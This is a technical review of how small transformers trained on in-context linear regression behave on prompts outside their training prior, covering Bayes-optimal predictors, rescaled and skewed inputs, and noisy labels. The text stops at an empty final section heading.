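# How transformers trained for in-context regression behave on prompts outside their training prior

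## Prompts, priors and what it means to fall outside them

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to take up a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It became familiar through large language models, which can translate a French word after seeing a few others paired with their English translations. These models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information across the positions of a sequence. Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, so it is hard to tell whether a correct answer reflects learning from the examples or recall of something similar. Since 2022, researchers have worked around this problem by training small transformers on synthetic problems from a distribution they choose. A common choice is regression, which means predicting a number from a list of other numbers.

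An in-context regressor is a transformer trained to take a prompt of k example pairs (x, y) and a query input, and predict the output for the query. The prior is the distribution over functions, inputs and noise that generates the training prompts. On prompts from the prior, in-context regressors make predictions close to the best possible. It is less clear how they behave on prompts outside it, such as those with larger-scale inputs, label noise that was absent from training, or functions the prior does not contain. A regressor might still work like a textbook learning algorithm, fall back on the functions it met in training, or fail without any pattern. There is still no general theory of in-context learning under distribution shift, as *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

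### The standard setup

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the setup that much later work copies. For each prompt they draw a weight vector w from N(0, I), so its 20 entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. They draw the inputs from the same distribution, independently of w, and compute each output as y = w·x, without noise. The prompt does not include w. The model is a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters. They train it from scratch on these prompts alone, 64 at a time for 500,000 steps, which amounts to 32 million different weight vectors.

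Training uses every prefix of the prompt. The model predicts the first output from the first input alone, the second output from one complete pair and the second input, and so on up to 40 pairs. The loss is the average squared error over these predictions, so a single model is trained to predict from any number of examples from zero to 40.

With these distributions, w·x has variance 20. Dividing the squared error by 20 gives the normalised error, which is 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

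Linear regression is well suited to studying in-context learning because statisticians already know the right answers, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes. A researcher can compute the best possible prediction for a prompt and compare it with the transformer's output.

### The best possible prediction

Suppose the model outputs the number m for a prompt P. Its expected squared error on that prompt is

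E[(y − m)² | P] = Var(y | P) + (E[y | P] − m)²

The variance does not depend on m, so the best output is E[y | P], the mean of y given everything in the prompt. Training averages the error over prompts from the prior, and giving the best output for every prompt minimises that average. The function that maps each prompt to its posterior mean is called the Bayes predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build their theory on the same split. They call the average variance the posterior variance, which no model can remove. The average squared difference is their Bayes gap, which better training or a larger model can shrink.

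For linear functions the Bayes predictor has the form ŵ·x, where x is the query and ŵ is the posterior mean of the weights. Write X for the matrix whose rows are the example inputs and Y for the column of labels. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w | X, Y) ∝ p(w) × p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₖ | xₖ, w)

Without noise, each example is an exact equation that w must satisfy. These equations fully determine the part of w inside the space spanned by the example inputs. They give no information about the part orthogonal to that space, and because the two parts are independent under N(0, I), the posterior mean of the orthogonal part remains zero. The posterior mean of w is therefore the shortest vector that fits the examples, which is the minimum-norm least-squares solution, as Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) point out in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*. In 20 dimensions, the expected normalised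 error after k examples is 1 − k/20, which is one half after ten examples and zero after twenty.

Now let the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², and let each weight have prior variance τ². The Bayes predictor becomes ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The penalty pulls the weights towards zero more strongly when the labels are noisier or the prior is tighter around zero. As σ² approaches zero, the formula reduces to least squares. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on eight-dimensional problems with different combinations of σ² and τ², then tested which ridge penalty best reproduced each model's predictions. In every combination, it was the penalty given by Bayes' rule.

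Neither formula is special to a prior centred on zero. For weights from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general version:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (XᵀY + σ²Σ⁻¹μ)

With no examples this reduces to μ, the prior mean, and each further example moves the estimate away from μ and towards the data.

A prior can also be a finite list of weight vectors. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) train on a fixed pool of such vectors, with eight-dimensional inputs and noise variance σ² = 0.25. The Bayes predictor for this prior uses a weighted average of the pool members, with each member's weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples. This average always lies within the convex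 hull of the pool, whereas a ridge regression estimate can fall outside it.

### Rare prompts, impossible prompts and misspecified priors

Researchers use "out of distribution" for prompts that relate to the prior in quite different ways. The key concept is the prior's support, which is the set of functions or prompts to which the prior gives positive probability or, for continuous quantities, positive density.

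A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so no finite input or weight vector lies outside the support of the standard prior. Rescaled inputs, inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others, and very large weights are rare under this prior but not impossible. For example, the squared length of a 20-dimensional input averages 20. Tripling an input of that squared length raises it to 180, which an input drawn from N(0, I) exceeds with probability of about 10⁻²⁷. Training in the standard setup involves at most 1.3 billion inputs, so in practice it never includes one this large. The Bayes-optimal prediction for a prompt of tripled inputs is still minimum-norm least squares, as it is for an ordinary prompt.

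Noisy labels can take a prompt outside the support of a noiseless training prior. With 20 unknown weights and up to 20 examples, some weight vector fits any set of labels exactly, so the prompt stays inside the support. But the first 20 pairs determine the weight vector w, so the noiseless prior allows only one label for the next input, and a noisy label misses that value with probability one. From the 21st pair on, no weight vector could have produced the prompt, and its prior density is zero. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, describe the consequence with the ratio p(x, y)/p(x), where x is the whole prompt and y is the answer. When p(x) is zero, the ratio is zero over zero. The Bayes predictor then has no value, and the training distribution alone does not supply one, as Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) observe for language-model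 instructions in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*.

Noise in the prior prevents this breakdown. If the training labels carry Gaussian noise, every hypothesis gives some density to every label, however badly it fits, so the denominator is never zero. A posterior then exists even when the prior is misspecified, meaning that it contains no hypothesis matching the process behind the data. For example, if the labels come from a weight vector outside the finite pool of Raventós and colleagues, the exponential weights still add up to one, and the predictor still averages pool members. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the member closest to the true vector. The resulting prediction is wrong, but a researcher can calculate the size of the error in advance.

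Rare and impossible prompts are mathematically distinct but hard to tell apart in practice, because a finite training run contains neither. Müller and colleagues make this point about regression, and Tong and colleagues make it about instructions that are possible but too uncommon to learn from. The distinction still affects how to interpret a failure, because only a rare prompt has a correct Bayesian answer for the model to miss.

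A second set of terms, independent of the first, describes which part of the prompt has changed. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs between training and test prompts, such as tripling the inputs. Task shift is a change in the distribution of the function or of the label noise, such as tripling the weights or adding noise to labels that were clean in training. Of these two task shifts, only the added noise can take a prompt out of the support.

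### Why the input distribution drops out

Covariate shift has a property that makes it especially useful as a test. When the prior generates inputs and weights independently, the joint density of a weight vector and a set of examples is

p(w) × p(x₁) p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(xₖ) p(yₖ | xₖ, w)

The posterior is this expression divided by its integral over w. The factors p(xᵢ) do not contain w, so they come out of the integral and cancel. The posterior for a given prompt therefore does not depend on the input distribution, and neither does the formula that Raventós and colleagues derive for its mean. Two models trained with the same weight and noise distributions have the same Bayes predictor to learn, even if one is trained on inputs from N(0, I) and the other on inputs three times as large.

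Garg and colleagues generate test inputs with a skewed covariance matrix, which leaves the Bayes predictor unchanged. Task shift can change the predictor. When Panwar and colleagues put a skewed covariance matrix Σ into the prior on the weights, the predictor selects the vector with the smallest value of wᵀΣ⁻¹w among those that fit the examples, instead of the shortest.

The training prior implies the correct answer even on rescaled or skewed inputs, so a regressor that fails on them is making an approximation error. The network matches the Bayes predictor where training prompts were common and departs from it elsewhere. Training allows this because the loss weights each departure by the density of the prompt, and at a density near 10⁻²⁷ even a large departure adds almost nothing to the loss. Limited model size also contributes. On noiseless data, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer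 transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent, models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and only those with eight or more layers matched least squares.

Wakayama and Suzuki quantify the argument by proving that when the input distribution shifts, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. Their theorem assumes bounded inputs and a simplified transformer that attends equally to all examples, so it does not apply directly to the standard setup, which has Gaussian inputs. A parallel result in classical statistics, restated in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), is that ordinary maximum likelihood needs no correction for covariate shift when the model class contains the true function.

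The Bayes predictor is the same function under any input distribution, but its error depends on that distribution. Suppose a single weight has prior N(0, 1) and the noise variance is 0.25. One example at x = 1 cuts the variance of the weight from 1 to 0.2, while one example at x = 1/3 cuts it only to 0.69. A model may therefore do worse on small inputs even if its predictions are optimal, so the fair comparison is with the Bayes predictor on the same prompts.

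The cancellation also requires the prior on the weights to be independent of the inputs. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, contrast the classical model, in which a new input does not change the posterior, with one whose prior on the parameters depends on the inputs. If training always paired inputs three times as large with weights a third as large, the size of the inputs would be evidence about the weights, and it would be correct to shrink the estimate when the inputs are large.

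### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the weight w is a single number, training inputs are drawn from N(0, 1), and the label noise has variance 0.25. In the test prompt, the true weight is 10 and every x, including the query, is 1. For simplicity, we set each label to its mean, 10.

Under a N(0, 1) prior on w, the probability of a weight at least as far from zero as 10 is about 10⁻²³. The ridge formula still applies. With XᵀX = k, XᵀY = 10k and a penalty of 0.25, the posterior mean is 10k/(k + 0.25). One example brings it to 8.0 and ten bring it to 9.76, so the data quickly outweigh the prior. The posterior is too confident at first. After one example its standard deviation is 0.45, so the true weight is more than four standard deviations from the mean.

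If the Gaussian prior is replaced with a uniform one on the interval from −1 to 1, the weight 10 has no prior density and the prior is misspecified. The noise model still yields a posterior, but it lies entirely inside the interval and concentrates near 1 as examples arrive. Its mean is 0.97 after one example and 0.997 after ten, and it cannot exceed 1 however much data there is.

| Predictor | Prediction, k = 1 | Prediction, k = 10 | Normalised error, k = 10 |
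|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bayes, N(0, 1) prior | 8.0 | 9.76 | 0.0006 |
| Bayes, uniform prior on [−1, 1] | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.81 |
| Always the prior mean | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here the normalised error is the squared error divided by 100, the square of the true output.

Removing noise from the prior changes both Bayesian rows. The Gaussian prior then predicts exactly 10 after one example. The uniform prior gives no prediction, because no weight between −1 and 1 could have produced the label 10. If the test labels are noisy and the same input appears once with the label 10 and once with 10.4, the noiseless Gaussian prior gives no prediction either.

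### What each behaviour predicts

Two predictors can have the same average error but be wrong on different prompts, so error alone is a poor guide to what a model is doing. A better measure, used by both Akyürek and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues, is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of a reference predictor on the same prompts. Raventós and colleagues tested transformers on new weight vectors from N(0, I), where the finite-pool predictor and ridge regression disagree. With pools of up to about 64 vectors, the transformer performed like the finite-pool predictor and did badly on the new vectors. Beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors, longer training brought its predictions closer to ridge regression, although the pool was still finite and its Bayes predictor was still the weighted average. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*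 (2026) tests its own eight-dimensional models against the same two references.

If an in-context regressor behaves as a learning algorithm, its predictions on shifted prompts stay close to those of a specific estimator, and its error falls at the same rate as that estimator's as examples are added. It should also share the estimator's symmetries. Tripling every label should triple the prediction under both least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Tripling every input, including the query, but not the labels should leave a least-squares prediction unchanged.

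When a model returns to the prior instead, its predictions stay within the range of the training functions, and further examples do not remove the error. If the prior is centred on zero, the outputs are too small, and the normalised error levels off at a value below 1 that approaches 1 as the true weights grow. With the uniform prior above, this value is 0.81 for a true weight of 10 and 0.98 for a true weight of 100. Bayes' rule requires this behaviour if the model was trained on weights from the uniform prior, but it is an approximation error if the model was trained on Gaussian weights, because the correct answer after ten examples was then 9.76.

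A model fails erratically when its predictions match none of the references. The signs are that its error rises with more examples while the reference's error falls, that models trained from different random starting points make different predictions, and that its normalised error exceeds 1, which is worse than always predicting zero. The last sign is less reliable when labels are noisy, because the normalised error of least squares can also exceed 1 when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

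On noiseless prompts in the standard setup, least squares and the Bayes predictor are the same function, so comparing a model with them cannot distinguish the explanations. The two predictors differ only when the training tasks come from a finite pool, the weights are bounded, or the training labels are noisy. On a prompt with zero density under the prior, the Bayes predictor is undefined, but a researcher can still compare the model with least squares or the prior mean.

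## Rescaled and skewed inputs: the 2022 tests of a 20-dimensional regressor

Garg and colleagues tested their own model, the 12-layer network of the standard setup, and many later studies of shifted prompts build on those tests. On ordinary prompts, the network's normalised error is 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples, so the network comes close to it but does not match it.

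Recalling training problems cannot explain this accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that a model that picked the closest match to the true weight vector from the 32 million in its training would still have an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 weight vectors, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5, and its accuracy was close to the main model's. The network must therefore compute something from the examples in the prompt. But many computations agree with least squares on ordinary inputs, so distinguishing between them requires unusual inputs.

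The tests below change only the inputs, so the Bayes predictor is still minimum-norm least squares. All but the rescaling tests keep the average squared length of an input at 20, as in training, to separate the effect of the input distribution's shape from the effect of the inputs' size. The paper also tests two task shifts, noisy labels and rescaled weights.

### Unusual queries

When the query is an exact copy of one of the example inputs, the prompt already contains the answer, and the model's error is 0.001 with 10 or 20 examples and 0.0005 with 40. For an ordinary query, no method can get the average error below 0.5 from ten examples.

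The other extreme is a query orthogonal to every example input, which is possible with up to 19 examples. The best prediction is then the prior mean of zero, which has an error of 1. The model's error is close to 1, as is the error of a much smaller network with 3 layers and 0.2 million parameters. Both results agree with minimum-norm least squares.

Garg and colleagues also kept the examples fixed and multiplied the query by a constant. The error barely changed when the query was between one sixteenth and twice its usual length, and it grew slowly outside that range. Along a random line through the origin, the predictions followed the true linear function when the query's length was near the range common in training. With fewer than 20 examples, they followed the projection of that function onto the span of the examples, which is again the least-squares answer.

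A further test separates the examples from the query by sign. For each prompt, the authors fix the sign of each coordinate across all the examples, so the first coordinate might always be positive and the second always negative. The examples then lie in one of about a million orthants, the 20-dimensional equivalent of quadrants, and an ordinary query almost certainly lies in another. The error is 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. This rules out a method that averages the labels of nearby examples, because its error would be far larger. However, the two errors are three and seven times those on ordinary prompts, so the authors' conclusion that the mismatch does not affect the model is too strong.

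The fixed signs also skew the inputs by moving their mean far from zero. The inputs' mean square is about 13 in the direction of the mean and 0.36 in every perpendicular direction, whereas in training it is 1 in all directions. The orthant test is therefore partly a test of skewed inputs, and a fairly demanding one, because an ordinary query depends equally on all 20 directions.

### Skewed inputs and random subspaces

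To test skew directly, Garg and colleagues draw inputs whose variance along the i-th of 20 random perpendicular directions is proportional to 1/i². They keep the average squared length at 20, so the variances run from 12.5 down to 0.03. The strongest direction accounts for 63% of the output's variance, and the ten weakest together account for 3%.

The model matches least squares up to about ten examples, while the error falls steeply. After that the model's error levels off, while that of least squares keeps falling and reaches zero at 20 examples. In most cases the model still has less than half the error of a nearest-neighbour method. The steep early fall requires good estimates of only the few weights for the strong directions. The plateau probably reflects poor estimates of the weights for the weak directions, although 20 noiseless examples determine those exactly too. A model could ignore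 the ten weakest directions and still have a normalised error of only 0.03.

In another test, the inputs come from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Ten examples are then enough to determine the answer to the query, so least squares reaches zero error at ten. The model's error is 0.036 at 10 examples, 0.0014 at 20 and 0.00057 at 40. On ordinary 20-dimensional inputs, its error is 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40, so the error in the subspace is about twice as large for the same ratio of examples to dimensions.

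The authors infer from this result that the model has a valid way of orthogonalising its inputs, because between 10 and 20 examples the inputs are linearly dependent, which they describe as unlike the training prompts. But training does include dependent inputs. Any 21 vectors in 20 dimensions are dependent, and full-length training prompts contain 41 inputs, including the final query. Training also begins with a curriculum of easier problems, in which the inputs first occupy only five coordinates and gain one more every 2,000 steps. From step 10,000 to step 12,000, the prompts therefore contain up to 20 examples from a 10-dimensional subspace. The curriculum may not matter much to the result, since models trained without it behaved similarly in most of the tests.

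The random choice of subspace also makes the test mild. The training distribution N(0, I) has no preferred directions, so training covered every direction in the test subspace equally. The first ten inputs of an ordinary prompt also span a random 10-dimensional subspace, so a test prompt differs only from the eleventh input onward, when each new input lies within the span of the first ten instead of partly outside it. The test would be harder if all training inputs had come from one fixed subspace, because some test directions would then be new to the model.

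The experiment code that Tsipras and Garg (2022) released as *in context learning* draws the random subspace only once per evaluation and uses it for all 1,280 test prompts. It does the same with the skewed directions. The published confidence intervals therefore reflect variation between prompts, but not between subspaces or sets of directions.

### Inputs of the wrong size

The transformer's errors are largest when Garg and colleagues multiply all the inputs, including the query, by the same factor. With 40 examples, its reported error is 0.30 at a factor of 1/3, 0.013 at 1/2, 0.043 at 2 and 0.58 at 3. Least squares has zero error at every scale.

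How bad these errors are depends on how they were normalised. Multiplying the inputs by s multiplies the output variance by s², to 20s². If the reported values are squared errors divided by 20s², always predicting zero scores 1 at every scale, and the model scores well below that at a scale of 1/3. If they are squared errors divided by 20 alone, always predicting zero scores only 0.11 at a scale of 1/3, and the model's error is 2.7 times as large.

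| Factor on the inputs | Reported error | Score for always predicting zero, if the divisor is 20 | Model's normalised error, if the divisor is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 9 | 0.064 |

The sources conflict on whether the divisor used to normalize the squared error changes with the scale. Garg and colleagues define their error as the squared error divided by the number of dimensions, and the code of Tsipras and Garg divides by 20 whatever the scale. But the published plot of the rescaling tests fits a divisor that changes with the scale. Its axis ends at 1, and it has a single least-squares curve for all the scales. With a divisor of 20, the curve for tripled inputs would start near 9, and least squares would need a separate curve for each scale. The results for rescaled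 weights also fit a changing divisor. Shrinking the weights to a third doubles the reported error, from 0.0006 to 0.0012. With a fixed divisor, the model would be making larger absolute errors on smaller outputs, which is unlikely.

The reported errors are probably already divided by the rescaled variance, though the code leaves some doubt. If so, at every scale tested the model does better than always predicting zero, but at a factor of 3 it explains less than half of the variance.

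Comparing the results for rescaled inputs with those for rescaled weights avoids the problem of normalisation. In a prompt with tripled inputs, each label is w·(3x). Dividing the inputs by 3 and leaving the labels alone gives a prompt with ordinary inputs and the weight vector 3w. Least squares makes the same prediction for both prompts, so a network that computed it would have the same error on both. The output variance is also the same, so the ratio of the two errors does not depend on the divisor used to normalise them, provided both tests used the same one. The error with tripled inputs is 21 times the error with tripled weights. The ratio is 27 at a factor of 2, 16 at 1/2 and 250 at 1/3.

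Ridge regression with a fixed penalty does not fit the results either. As the inputs grow, the penalty matters less and ridge regression gets closer to least squares, whereas the model gets worse when they are scaled by 2 or 3, under either normalisation. The model handles a small query when the examples are ordinary, and small labels when the inputs are ordinary, which suggests that the difficulty is in estimating the weights from example inputs of an unfamiliar size. An iterative solver with step sizes suited to one scale would have the same difficulty, stopping short of the solution on small inputs and overshooting it on large ones. For a simplified attention layer, an exact formula gives the size of the effect.

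### Variation between training runs and the effect of size

Garg and colleagues repeated the tests with three sizes of network, from 0.2 to 9.5 million parameters, on problems of 10 to 50 dimensions. In each case they trained three models from different random seeds and gave each model twice as many examples as dimensions. The three models agree closely on ordinary prompts. They differ widely with either skewed inputs or examples from a single orthant once the problem has 30 or more dimensions, and with doubled inputs even at 10 dimensions.

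Some of the spread for skewed inputs may come from differences between tests rather than between models, because the released code draws a new set of skewed directions for each trained model. Doubling the inputs involves no random directions, so the spread there must come from the models.

Larger networks did considerably better on skewed inputs and on the orthant test in most cases, even where they were only slightly better on ordinary prompts. This is expected if the errors come from a limited approximation to least squares. Performance on doubled inputs showed no clear trend with network size, likely because training hardly constrains the model on inputs that large. In 20 dimensions, only about one ordinary input in 250 million is as long as a typical doubled one. Training included about five such inputs, presumably all in different prompts, and never a prompt made up of them. Training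 runs that agree on ordinary prompts can therefore make quite different predictions on doubled inputs, which is one of the signs of erratic failure.

"What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?" says that the model's error "degrades gracefully" and stays close to that of least squares for skewed inputs, single-orthant examples and noisy labels, but that the model is less robust when the inputs are rescaled. The phrase is fair for the random subspace test and acceptable for the orthant test, where the error is several times the usual one but still small. For skewed inputs it is accurate up to about ten examples, after which least squares keeps improving and the model does not. It would be wrong for rescaled inputs, where the reported error grows 13-fold when the scaling factor goes from 2 to 3, and 23-fold when it goes from 1/2 to 1/3.

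### Larger shifts and later models

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, deliberately chose more extreme inputs. They argue that two models that both minimise the training loss perfectly will look different only on prompts that training almost never produces, so a test should concentrate on those. They trained transformers of 12 and 16 layers on 10-dimensional problems with inputs from N(0, I). At test time they moved the mean of every coordinate from 0 to 2 (a "mild" shift) or 4 ("severe"), which raises the average squared length of an input from 10 to 50 or 170. As in the orthant test, the inputs become large along one direction, but the mean square in that direction is 41 or 161 rather than 13.

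To see whether transformers are special, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained simpler networks on the same problems. These networks process each example separately, average the results and combine the average with the query. On ordinary prompts they learned from the examples but were less accurate than the transformers, even though their output, like that of least squares, doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Under the mild shift, the transformers lost accuracy gradually while the simpler networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither kind could learn from the examples. The ranking of models on ordinary prompts did not predict their ranking under shift.

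The plots show raw squared errors. Always predicting zero gives an error of 50 under the mild shift and 170 under the severe one, so a higher curve after the shift does not by itself show a worse fit. But a harder statistical problem does not explain the failure under the severe shift, because ten independent inputs determine the weights exactly when the labels have no noise, whatever the inputs' mean.

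Later papers that repeat the skewed-input test describe the results less favourably. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) lists skewed inputs among the cases in which the transformer's performance "notably degrades". The results also depend somewhat on architecture. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) tests a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, as an iterative algorithm repeats a step. It handles skewed inputs better than a standard transformer, which the paper attributes to a bias towards simpler solutions rather than to mastery of the true algorithm.

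In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer networks with code based on that of Garg and colleagues. Most of their tasks are polynomials in one variable, with training inputs between −1 and 1. Training never includes inputs outside that range, whereas the Gaussian setup can produce long inputs. As the inputs move further out, the predictions stop following the true function and settle at fixed limits, regardless of the examples. They also trained a network on nonlinear functions of ten variables, which also lost accuracy when they widened the range of the inputs.

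Part of the cause is a normalisation layer just before the output, which limits the size of the network's last internal vector. Naim and colleagues prove that this layer puts an upper bound on every prediction. Least-squares predictions have no such bound, so no network with this layer can match least squares on all prompts. Garg and colleagues' model also has this layer, but the bound does not explain its error on tripled inputs, because tripled weights produce outputs just as large and the model predicts those far more accurately.

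Naim and colleagues also measured how attention spreads over the prompt when the examples are ordinary and only the range of the query is widened. They counted the contributing positions as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights, which equals the number of positions when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single position has all the weight. With queries up to nine times the training limit, this count fell to about 1.8 on average in the first layer, so most of the prompt had little influence there. Networks they trained with flatter attention still failed under shift, so the concentration cannot be the whole cause.

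Another possible cause is the training data. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that the model of Garg and colleagues trained on inputs from one fixed distribution. Such a network can store the usual scale of the inputs in its parameters instead of estimating it from each prompt, with no increase in training loss. Naim and colleagues tried a wider range of training data, which changed the size of the errors but did not remove the failure. The explanation could still be right, because a network trained on one wider distribution can also store a single scale. It would have to estimate the scale only if the scale varied from prompt to prompt.

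## Noisy labels given to a model trained on clean ones

Adding noise to the labels can make the Bayes predictor undefined, whereas changing the inputs does not affect it. Garg and colleagues trained their network only on noiseless prompts, then tested it on examples with labels w·x + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, 1). They measured its error against the noiseless output for the query.

Each pair in a prompt with noisy labels looks ordinary, because the noise raises the variance of a label only from 20 to 21 and does not change the inputs. However, from the 21st pair on, no weight vector fits all the labels, so the prompt is outside the support of the noiseless prior. After 40 pairs, the squared residuals of the best linear fit sum to about 20, whereas in training they summed to zero.

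### What least squares and ridge regression would do

Least squares still works on these prompts. With at least 20 examples, its estimate is ŵ = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where ε is now the column of noise terms. For a query from N(0, I), the expected squared error is σ² times the expected trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs and k > d + 1, this trace averages d/(k − d − 1). Dividing by the signal variance d gives the normalised error:

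σ²/(k − d − 1)

For k < d − 1, the same calculation for the minimum-norm fit gives

1 − k/d + σ²k/(d(d − k − 1))

The term 1 − k/d comes from the directions that the examples do not cover, and the last term comes from the noise. In 20 dimensions, the expected error is infinite at 19, 20 and 21 examples.

If the noise variance is known to be 1, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of 1. The table compares the two methods for d = 20 and σ² = 1. The ridge values come from a random-matrix approximation.

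| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.048 |

The least-squares error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) notes that researchers have known of a similar effect in least squares for decades, and traces the peak to small eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the example inputs barely vary. If s is the singular value of X for such a direction, least squares divides by s to recover the weight, which turns the noise into an error of variance σ²/s². The smallest singular value of a 20 × 20 Gaussian matrix has a median of about 0.12, so noise of variance 1 becomes an error of variance about 67. Ridge regression with the right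 penalty leaves an error of σ²/(s² + σ²), which never exceeds the prior variance of 1.

### The peak in the trained network

Garg and colleagues found that the network closely tracks least squares except when the number of examples is near 20, and that its error also shows double descent. It does not behave like ridge regression with a penalty of 1. They say there is no reason to expect this, since it was trained without noise.

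With up to 20 examples, the Bayes predictor is still minimum-norm least squares, so a model that follows Bayes' rule under its training prior must make worse predictions as the number of examples approaches 20. From the 21st example onward, the rule gives no prediction, so only the fall in error after the peak shows how the model behaves outside the support of that prior.

The peak also rules out some algorithms the network might be using. One step of gradient descent from zero multiplies by the singular value s where least squares divides by it, so it cannot magnify noise in the weak directions. Averaging the labels of nearby examples cannot magnify it either. A network with this peak must come close to inverting XᵀX, even in directions that the examples barely cover.

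The height of the peak depends on how exact the inversion is. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) reviews earlier work showing that a larger ridge penalty lowers the peak without moving it, and that the peak disappears at the optimal penalty. After 20 examples, the network's error on clean prompts is 0.02 and that of least squares is zero, so the network's inversion is only approximate. Ridge regression with a penalty of about 0.02 would have a similar error on clean prompts. With unit noise, its error at 20 examples would be close to 1, instead of infinite as for least squares.

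This estimate may partly resolve a conflict between two papers. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the same architecture in 20 dimensions with noise of standard deviation 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They write that near 20 examples, least squares makes large errors while the transformer keeps improving, which contradicts the double descent that Garg and colleagues describe. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the lightly penalised ridge regression above would have an error of about 0.30 at 15 examples and 0.25 at 20, so it would show no clear peak. At a standard deviation of 1 it should show a peak, unless Cheng and colleagues' network inverts less exactly. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) provides separate evidence for the peak. It reports that adversarial perturbations change a clean-trained transformer's predictions most when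 the number of examples is near the dimension, and that training with label noise made the model much more stable.

Cheng and colleagues also tried other kinds of noise. They estimate that the transformer performs about as well as it does without noise up to a standard deviation of 0.45 for Gaussian noise, but only up to 0.23 for multiplicative noise, where each label becomes w·x(1 + ε). They suggest that transformers may not generalise well to such unusual noise. But the labels have a variance of 20, so multiplicative noise at 0.23 adds a variance of about 1.06, five times as much as Gaussian noise at 0.45. Measured by added variance, the transformer tolerates more multiplicative noise than Gaussian noise.

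They also corrupted between 1 and 16 labels per prompt by up to 100 units. The transformer was more stable than least squares, especially for large corruptions. This stability might come from the normalisation layer before the output rather than from any ability to detect outliers. That layer, which Naim and colleagues analysed, limits the size of every prediction, while one bad label can move a least-squares prediction without limit.

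### Two explanations for the match

One explanation is that the network learned a procedure similar to least squares, which works on any labels. The other is that it learned a smooth function that agrees with the Bayes predictor on consistent prompts and changes little when the labels become slightly inconsistent.

Training on clean prompts does not determine how the network treats inconsistent ones. On clean prompts with more than 20 examples, a method that fitted the first 20 and ignored the rest would have zero training loss, and so would least squares with unequal weights on the examples. With noisy labels, the error of the method that stops at 20 would stay at its peak. The network's error falls along with that of least squares, so the network must be combining information from the later examples with the first 20, which supports the first explanation.

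The second explanation can account for the same result, because least squares is a natural way to extend the Bayes predictor to noisy labels. It is the limit of ridge regression as the noise variance goes to zero. A network that summarises the examples by the sums XᵀX and XᵀY, as attention can, would arrive at least squares without having learned anything about noise. Unit noise also moves the labels only slightly. After 40 examples, the label vector has length about 29 and lies only about 4.5 from the nearest set of labels that a linear function fits exactly.

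Larger noise would better test whether the model matches least squares. Least-squares predictions are linear in the labels, so for k > d + 1 the error should grow in proportion to σ² however large the noise is. If a function matches least squares only near consistent prompts, its error would eventually depart from this proportionality as the noise increases.

The tests with rescaled inputs rule out exact least squares, because the network fails on tripled inputs even with clean labels. An approximate solver tuned to inputs of the usual size would fit both results. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) describes a plausible candidate. In transformers trained on noisy regression with σ = 0.1, accuracy improves at a rate matching an iterative Newton method for inverting XᵀX + λI, which is far faster than gradient descent. This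 shows that a network trained on noisy labels can behave like a solver, but not how one trained on clean labels handles inconsistent ones.

### Training at one noise level and testing at another

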